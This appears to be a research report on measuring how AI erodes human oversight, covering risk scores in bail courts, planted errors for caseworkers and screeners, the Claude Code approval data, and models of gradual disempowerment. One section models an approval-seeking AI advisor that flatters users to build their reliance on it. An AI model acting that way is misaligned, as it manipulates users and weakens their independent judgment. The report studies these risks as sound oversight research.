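The double wedge avoids these biases but is less precise. In simulations of automation bias with a strong habit, like the one in the example, it took about 175 people for its estimate of the average global effect to be closer to the truth than the case-by-case estimate. It took more than 800 people for a habit half as strong, and about 3,700 for one a quarter as strong. Slow erosion is therefore the hardest kind to detect, even with a good design.

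### Hiding a risk score from a judge

In a court with one judge, randomising case by case may be the only option. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, for everyone at a first bail hearing. They gave the judge the score and its recommendation only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors couldn't influence which scores the judge saw.

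The first year of the trial provided 1,891 cases. Imai and colleagues found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the score's recommendation, including in cases where the judge hadn't seen it. The counts are as follows.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
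|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge disagreed with the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| – when it was for cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| – when it was for release without cash bail | 15% | 11% |

The score barely changed how many people had to pay, but it influenced which people did. The hidden scores also provide the baseline that most studies of overrides lack. A judge who disagreed with 24.5% of the recommendations would have disagreed with about 30% without seeing them, so the 24.5% figure alone might overstate the judge's independence.

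Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to find out whether the score improved the judge's decisions, but they couldn't observe how defendants required to post cash bail would have behaved if released without it. Randomisation gets around this because the groups with and without the score should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released without cash bail.

Suppose that in every 100 cases with the score hidden, the judge releases 60 people who behave well and 15 who don't. With the score shown, the figures are 62 and 13. The judge has made two fewer mistaken releases. Two more people who would behave well also went free, so two fewer had to pay bail unnecessarily. The total number of mistakes has therefore fallen by four per 100 cases, although nobody knows how many there were to begin with.

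In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement from the score. For missed court dates, the raw counts imply 0.8 more mistakes per 100 cases with the score than without it, with a standard error of nearly 4. The score might therefore have made decisions somewhat better or somewhat worse.

They also estimated how well the court would have done by following the score alone. They could calculate only a range, because this would have meant releasing some people from whom the judge required bail. Even so, following the score alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. Deferring to it completely would have made this court's decisions worse, whereas most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have made better decisions by following their algorithm.

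The Dane County judge saw the score in about half of all cases and may have applied lessons from it to the others. Imai and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no evidence of them, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect them. A court could keep hiding the score at random for several years and track how much more often the judge's decisions differ from its recommendation when it is hidden than when it is shown. If that gap grew, it would mean that the score had more influence on the judge, though that influence would not necessarily be bad.

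### Fake bombs in real suitcases

Randomisation helps to establish what caused a change. Researchers also need to know which recommendations were wrong, and they know this in advance when they have planted the errors themselves.

Airports have long tested their security staff in this way. Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without the fake image, in case she missed a real threat. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

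Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed four years of these tests at a European airport. The system inserted fake threats into about 2.9% of bags, which produced 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners. Some fake threats are much harder to spot than others, so a screener's score over a few tests depends heavily on luck. After about 100 tests, about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, but only if the tests were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of the fake threats.

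A stricter standard makes sense when a score has consequences for someone's job. Buser and colleagues recommend that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflect real differences, which by their formula requires about 170 tests. The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests where people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people detect real ones.

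But screeners may notice that a threat is fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine images from an airport's system. The threat looked artificial in about one image in six, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Such threats were easier to spot. Excluding them would have raised the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

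An error of this size does little harm if it stays constant, because it affects early and late measurements equally. But if the airport replaced its images with more realistic ones, screeners would seem to get worse.

### Planting errors in AI advice

The benefits agency could do something similar by occasionally showing a caseworker the opposite of what its AI recommended. The agency would know at once, without an audit, how often she caught these errors. It would also need test cases with correct advice, to measure how often she rejects it. Airport systems of this kind record only whether the screener detected the fake threat, so someone who stopped every bag would get a perfect score.

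Choosing realistic errors is harder with AI advice than with bombs. If the agency reverses good recommendations, many of the planted errors may be obvious, such as advice to approve a claim with no proof of income. The AI's real errors may be much subtler. The agency could reuse recommendations that auditors had found to be wrong, but a newer version of the AI might no longer make those mistakes. Researchers should keep the difficulty of the tests constant from year to year and report results for easy and hard tests separately.

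Planted errors can also prevent the erosion they are meant to measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and airports use fake threats partly to counter this. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and the agency plants errors in another 2%, caseworkers see three times as many errors as before and may check more carefully. More careful checking is good for claimants, but the results would understate the erosion at offices without such tests. The agency could plant errors at different rates at different sites to see how much the tests themselves improve checking.

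Tests on live cases need safeguards. A screener who misses a fake bomb harms nobody, but a caseworker who accepts a planted refusal could leave a family without money. The system should reveal the test before any decision takes effect, show the AI's real recommendation and ask the caseworker to decide again. In urgent medical cases, even a short delay could be dangerous, so a hospital could instead mix old scans with known diagnoses into the queue, provided radiologists can't recognise them by their dates.

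### Experts given wrong advice

Researchers have also studied wrong advice in experiments outside normal work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate. The researchers used a real model's own errors instead of planting them. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

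The AI reduced the experts' average error, but its advice also led them to some wrong answers. An answer counted as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for some genetic tests. Among the 560 answers with AI advice, experts changed 29 from wrong to correct by following good advice and 38 from correct to wrong by following bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues report these 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%.

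The 7% is a share of all answers, including those where the AI was right, so it greatly understates how often experts gave in to bad advice. Suppose the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of the threshold for 140 of the 560 answers, and the experts were initially right in 100 of these. They would have abandoned 38% of those correct answers. But some of the 38 switches may have happened by chance. An expert who estimates 27% one month might estimate 23% the next without any advice. A control group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

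For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. Time pressure increased the weight the experts gave the AI's estimate. In a statistical model of their final answers, this weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Harmful switches didn't become more common, with 19 in each condition. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. If the same is true at work, a rising caseload or the loss of senior staff could increase reliance on the AI even if nobody's attitude to it changed.

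People may also fail to learn that advice is wrong even when the evidence is in front of them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians in total, on a fictional disease and drug. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to the drug. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 of the physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians learned immediately whether each patient had recovered.

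The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice.

The physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, only because more of them got the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Physicians who trusted the labels gave themselves less opportunity to do this.

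This weakens the hopeful explanation for falling override rates, that people have learned from experience how good the AI is, because they may have learned the wrong lesson. But the physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, so they had little choice but to start by trusting it. A doctor with a full medical record would have other ways to notice a mistake.

### Why short experiments can't show erosion

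Experiments like the one with the pathologists mostly measure what Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect. Participants have little time to form habits and no time to lose a skill. They also know researchers are watching, and they often see far more errors than they would at work. In a trial with 28 decisions per person, an AI that errs 5% of the time would make only one or two errors for each participant to catch.

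Researchers can make a short experiment part of a long study by repeating it. The agency could give the same caseworkers an afternoon-long test of similar difficulty every year, at sites with the AI and sites still waiting for it. A decline only at the sites with the AI would be evidence of erosion.

### How many errors does a study need?

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the error-catch rate from 70% to 60% by comparing two groups of equal size. They want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the fall is real. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of AI errors they need in each group is

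n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.7, p₂ is 0.6 and p is their average, 0.65. The answer is about 356. These are errors by the AI, so the number of cases that people must review depends on how often the AI is wrong.

| Fall in the error-catch rate | AI errors per group | Cases per group if the AI errs 5% of the time | Cases per group if it errs 1% of the time |
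|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 50% | 93 | 1,900 | 9,300 |
| 70% to 60% | 356 | 7,100 | 35,600 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,377 | 27,500 | 137,700 |

These figures are right only if every error counts as independent evidence, but one careless reviewer may miss many errors. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of errors each reviewer sees and r measures how similar one reviewer's results are. With ten errors per reviewer and r = 0.1, the number of errors needed per group rises from 356 to 676. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, each group would need about 67,600 cases. A difference-in-differences study needs roughly double that number of errors in each group and period.

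Auditors must also find the errors. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, they would have to re-examine about 35,600 randomly chosen cases in each group to find 356.

With planted errors, 36 caseworkers could provide the 356 tests by taking ten each. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied ran about 820 tests a day, so it collected 356 in less than half a day. The correction for repeated tests of the same person still applies, but nobody has to search for the errors.

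A better AI therefore makes erosion harder to see in ordinary logs and can hide its consequences. Suppose the AI errs in 5% of cases and caseworkers catch 70% of its errors, so 1.5% of cases end with an uncaught error. The vendor then cuts the AI's error rate to 1%. Even if caseworkers now catch nothing, only 1% of cases end with an uncaught error. Appeals and complaints would probably fall even though the caseworkers had lost all effective control. Planted errors could still reveal the loss, because the agency can plant as many as it needs no matter how good the AI becomes.

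## Could these measurements warn of gradual disempowerment?

Planting errors in an AI's advice can show that caseworkers at a benefits agency no longer catch its mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a much larger problem, that people will lose their influence over economies, governments and culture. Several steps separate the first problem from the second, and the evidence from hospitals, lenders and courts concerns only the early steps.

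### From missed errors to lost influence

An organisation can keep control of its decisions even when its front-line staff check less. Suppose the caseworkers used to catch 70% of the AI's errors and now catch 40%, but a second team checks the same claims and catches half of the errors they miss. The agency still catches 40% + (60% × 50%) = 70% of the errors. This works only if the second team is reasonably independent. If it consults the same AI, it will probably miss many of the same errors.

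An agency that lost control of its benefit claims would still have to follow the law. Legislators could change who qualifies for benefits, courts could hear appeals and voters could elect a different government. Human influence would weaken across institutions only if these checks weakened too, perhaps because legislators and judges relied on AI in the same way. A benefits agency's override logs can't show whether that is happening. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that a state may neglect citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needs, which the logs can't show either.

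Even a severe loss of influence might be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence, and a measurement of current conditions can't establish that. The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons recovery might fail in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). AI systems in charge might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions might be too costly and complex. Studies of deskilling address only the loss of skills, and their results so far conflict.

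A theoretical model that MIT summarises suggests how people's loss of skills could harm everyone. People who get good answers from AI have less reason to learn for themselves, but their learning maintains the knowledge a society shares. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off. The model also has a tipping point, which depends on whether shared knowledge stays above a critical level.

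| Step | What could test it | Tested or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| People catch fewer of the AI's errors in one task | Planted errors or audits, compared with sites still waiting for the AI | Testable, with little long-run evidence |
| An organisation loses control of its decisions | Errors that survive every check, and the share of cases the AI decides alone | Testable from records that few organisations keep |
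| People lose influence across institutions | Whether voters, courts and legislators can still change what the AI systems do | Mostly assumed |
| People can't regain that influence | Trial shutdowns of the AI, which test recovery in one organisation at a time | Assumed |

The best reason to measure error-catching anyway is that it might decline years before the later steps occur, while people could still respond. Boudreaux thinks there may be no dramatic moment when people lose control, so he recommends watching trends, including how often people override AI and how much time they have to decide. But if people still caught most errors after ten years of working with an AI, that would be evidence against the idea that a human final say inevitably becomes a formality.

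### When the AI stops asking

An override rate covers only the cases people review. Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency review all 1,000 of the AI's recommendations and override 100, or 10%. Later the agency lets the AI decide 800 simple claims alone. Caseworkers review the remaining 200 and override 40, or 20%. The override rate has doubled even though people now reverse fewer than half as many decisions.

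The error-catch rate can also miss this change. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in each period, half of them among the 800 simple claims.

| | AI advises on all 1,000 claims | AI decides 800 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claims people review | 1,000 | 200 |
| AI errors in those claims | 100 | 50 |
| Errors people catch | 70 | 35 |
| Correct recommendations people reject | 30 | 5 |
| Override rate | 10% | 20% |
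| Error-catch rate | 70% | 70% |
| Share of all AI errors that people catch | 70% | 35% |

The caseworkers are as good at their jobs as before. They override more often only because the claims they still see are harder. Even if they used their extra time to catch all 50 errors in those claims, they would still catch fewer than when they reviewed everything.

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale for clinical AI that marks where this happens. The examples in the table are fictional.

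| Level | What the AI does | Example | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Gives information | Summarises the guidelines on a drug | Whether the doctor opens it |
| A1 | Gives advice | Recommends a dose | Overrides and caught errors |
| A2 | Prepares an action for a person to approve | Fills in a prescription for the doctor to sign | Overrides, caught errors and edits |
| A3 | Acts within set limits without asking about each case | Renews routine prescriptions | Errors found by audit, and later reversals |
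| A4 | Manages care and adapts over time | Adjusts a patient's treatment over several months | The same as A3, plus changes in what the AI handles |

Liu and Liu call the line between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary. Up to A2, a doctor must authorise each action before it happens. From A3 onwards, no recommendation waits for her answer, so she has nothing to override. The scale applies to a particular task in a particular workflow, so one product may be at A1 for diagnosis and A3 for prescriptions. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also rates each function separately, and considers how reversible a failure would be. An organisation that recorded the level of every task could report the share of its decisions at A3 or above alongside its override rate.

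Software developers have already crossed a similar line. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. It used to ask permission for many of these commands by default, and users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe. To test whether people would notice a bad one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the tool and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests.

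The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers, unless Anthropic chose at random when each person saw the dangerous command. Still, the experiment shows that human approval can be a weak safeguard when people face dozens of requests. Users were more careful with larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

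In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, replacing most requests for approval. The company reports that this check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. If so, users are safer and have given up a form of control they barely used. But users who switch stop producing the approvals and refusals that researchers would need to track their attention.

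Many users delegated more without any change in the default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of work steps rather than 5%. A researcher who had only the interruption data might think people were taking back control, and the approval data alone might suggest the opposite. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. People who trusted the tool from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

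### Who can settle a decision?

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) measures control by which groups can settle a decision. Its model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the matter by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

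Suppose five people decide by majority vote which of a region's hospitals to close. Any three of them can settle it, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions, all entirely human. If AI systems take over two of the seats, there are still ten such coalitions, but only one is entirely human, six contain two people and one AI, and three contain one person and two AIs. The three people can still win without an AI's vote, but only when they are unanimous. If an AI takes a third seat, the two remaining people need an AI's vote to win, and the three AIs can win without them.

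People lose influence in this example because they lose seats (which Moon and Boudreaux call disenfranchisement) and because AI systems gain them (enfranchisement). The model also includes a third route, agenda control, in which the AI decides what people get to choose from. If the five people keep all their seats, an AI might still pick three of the region's 20 hospitals for them to consider and recommend closing one. Suppose they reject its recommendation 40% of the time, as they did when they considered all 20. Their votes still decide the outcome and their override rate hasn't changed, but they can no longer choose to close any of the other 17 hospitals.

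An organisation could test for agenda control by occasionally adding an option the AI had left out, without telling people which one it was. If they chose it about as often as the AI's own options, the AI would be screening out things they wanted. If they almost never chose it, the AI would mostly be saving them time.

At the end point of the model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This would also be true of a human dictator, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as military applications, but a person who signs without reading would satisfy such a rule. Error-catch rates can help show whether the people in a coalition use their power.

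### Using AI more can also give people more control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that many proposed measures don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all of their code, they may just be getting more done. Boudreaux told RAND that AI had in many ways increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could make. He also writes down his ideas before he asks the AI anything, because he worries he will accept whatever it gives him.

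Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power either. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By its definition, deskilling disempowers people only when they needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. A caseworker who can no longer tell whether a family qualifies for help, for example, has lost a skill she needs to supervise the AI.

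The forum post suggests testing reviewers with planted errors. A reply points out that such tests tend to cover failures that are expected and easy to define. They can miss a reviewer who notices a problem but keeps quiet because she fears liability, or an organisation that is slow to act on what she reports. For example, an agency's staff could catch 90% of planted errors while their reports of real ones sat in a manager's inbox for months.

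Human control also isn't equally valuable everywhere. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the case for worrying depends on how well institutions served people to begin with. In the mid-Atlantic city where about 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm, fewer overrides would have reduced the judges' influence but probably improved the results. Measuring staff control also doesn't show how much influence defendants, patients or voters have over the same system.

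### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looks for disempowerment among ordinary users in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. AI models rated each conversation's "disempowerment potential", the risk that it would distort the user's picture of reality, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to hand over actions that ought to express their own values. For example, having the AI write every message to a partner might count, but asking it whether a statistic is correct would not.

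Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. That would still be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values, such as regret over a message the AI had drafted, appeared in 0.018%. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

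The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. An early warning system would look for this kind of trend, but the researchers could not determine its cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different users may have started sending ratings. A better chatbot could also produce the trend by giving people less to complain about. If 5 of every 100 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and improvements eliminate 25 complaints about other things, the share rises to 6.7% (5 of 75), even though the number of potentially disempowering conversations hasn't changed.

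The study treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the same person relies on the AI more each month. It also measures something different from the error-catch rate, since a user might spot every factual error in a chatbot's answer and still let the chatbot decide whether she should leave her husband.

User satisfaction is a poor warning sign. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but not when there were signs that they had adopted distorted beliefs, perhaps because people rarely know that they are mistaken.

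### An advisor that gains from being trusted

If people approve of advice that makes them more dependent, an AI that aims for approval has a reason to give more of it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this for an AI that can only talk. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. After each exchange,

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

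Here η is how much the AI's message builds reliance, and δ is how much reliance fades. A message that builds reliance, for instance through flattery, is slightly less helpful, so the person approves of the AI less at first. But a more reliant person questions the AI less and approves of it more in every later exchange. Building reliance therefore increases the AI's total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough.

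In Oberman's example, the message costs 0.1 units of approval. The first one adds 0.01 units to each later exchange, and the AI values each exchange 5% less than the one before. If a session has 15 exchanges, the first message can earn a return in the other 14:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

With 15 exchanges, the return is just below the cost of 0.1, and with 16 it is just above, at about 0.102. The AI's best strategy is therefore to build reliance in sessions of 16 exchanges but never in sessions of 15. If the relationship had no end and reliance never faded, the same formulas imply that the AI would send messages that build reliance for the first 64 exchanges, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time.

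A safety check on the first day would find no reliance. Oberman proves that checking only the starting level cannot guarantee a useful limit on the eventual loss. An outside limit on the AI's influence can reduce the loss, and erasing the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

Oberman's model gives a reason to repeat the same test of control over the years, but it isn't evidence that real AI systems behave this way. *Who's in Charge?* partly checked this with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting answers with a model of human preferences, of the kind that companies use in training, did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Oberman's model also leaves out skills lost through disuse and people who use advice to form their own plans. Its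 guarantees cover one relationship, not a society, where the officials who are supposed to limit the AI's influence may be relying on it themselves.

### Ten eroding organisations among 200

Suppose a regulator tests 200 organisations for a decline in error-catching, and 10 of them have one. With 80% power, the test detects 8 of the 10. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also flags about 9.5 of the other 190. More than half of the alarms are therefore false, even though the test is quite good by the usual standards. With 30% power, which may be more realistic for slow erosion, the test would produce only 3 true alarms and the same 9.5 false ones.

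If 100 of the 200 organisations were eroding, the original test would give 80 true alarms and 5 false ones. An alarm is therefore most likely to be correct when erosion is already widespread, which is late for a warning.

A second test of the flagged organisations helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. On average, it would then confirm 6.4 of the 8 true alarms and repeat only about 0.5 of the false ones. But a new computer system or a heavier caseload that caused one false alarm may well cause another. If half of the false alarms recurred, 6.4 true alarms and 4.75 false ones would remain after the second test. It is therefore better to follow up an alarm from office records with a test that uses planted errors than with another year of the same records.

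The total number of alarms can be useful even when the regulator can't trust any single one. If no organisation were losing control, about 10 of the 200 would still trigger a false alarm. A count of 17 or 18 suggests that about 10 are losing control, with a margin of error from about 1 to 19. For gradual disempowerment, the number of organisations losing control matters more than which ones they are. But this estimate also assumes that false alarms are independent, and an event such as a pandemic could set off dozens at once.

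### Which measures would have to move together?

A warning would be more convincing if several measures with different weaknesses got worse in the same organisations.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Error-catch rate on planted errors of constant difficulty | Falls compared with sites without the AI | Staff no longer take the tests seriously |
| Performance without the AI | Falls | Staff no longer need the skill |
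| Share of decisions the AI makes alone | Rises | The AI took over only trivial cases |
| Share of all AI errors that anyone corrects | Falls | The remaining errors are minor |
| How often people choose an option the AI left out | Rises | The AI was told to keep its lists short |
| Time needed to go back to human decisions | Rises | The organisation has a good backup system |

The most worrying combination is a falling error-catch rate, a growing share of decisions that the AI makes alone and a longer recovery time. Together they would mean that an organisation was giving the AI more authority while its staff became less able to check the AI's work and changing course became harder. If the AI decides more but people still catch most of its errors, the organisation is more likely to be dividing the work sensibly.

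Recovery time matters because an organisation can become dependent on an AI without any decline in its reviewers' skill. Suppose the benefits agency receives 1,000 claims a day and each caseworker can decide 20. It once had 50 caseworkers, but now the AI decides most claims and only 15 remain. If the AI failed, the remaining caseworkers could decide only 300 claims a day, so the backlog would grow by 700 claims a day. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The agency could do this by switching the AI off at one office for a week, with staff from other offices ready to help if claimants had to wait too long.

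None of these measures shows whether legislators, courts and voters could still get the AI systems changed. The institutions that matter most may also be the hardest to study. An army, for example, is unlikely to publish how often its officers reject a target recommended by AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists gradual disempowerment among the dangers of military AI. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that outside experts can verify, but that no comparable method exists for AI.

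Clear evidence could also take years to collect. Suppose an error-catch rate starts at 70% and falls by 2 percentage points a year at organisations with an AI, but stays the same elsewhere. With 356 independent planted tests a year in each group, researchers would not have an 80% chance of detecting the difference until the fifth year, when it reached 10 points. With 1,377 tests, they would have the same chance after about two and a half years. By the fifth year, there may be no organisations without AI left for comparison, and the AI may be making most decisions alone.

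The regulator could act on weaker evidence by accepting a false-positive rate of 20% instead of 5%. It would then reach the same chance of detecting the decline a little over a year sooner, but false alarms among the 190 healthy organisations would rise from 9.5 to 38. That increase is reasonable if an alarm leads to a few hundred more planted tests, but much too large if an alarm means that a hospital has to switch off an AI that finds blood clots.
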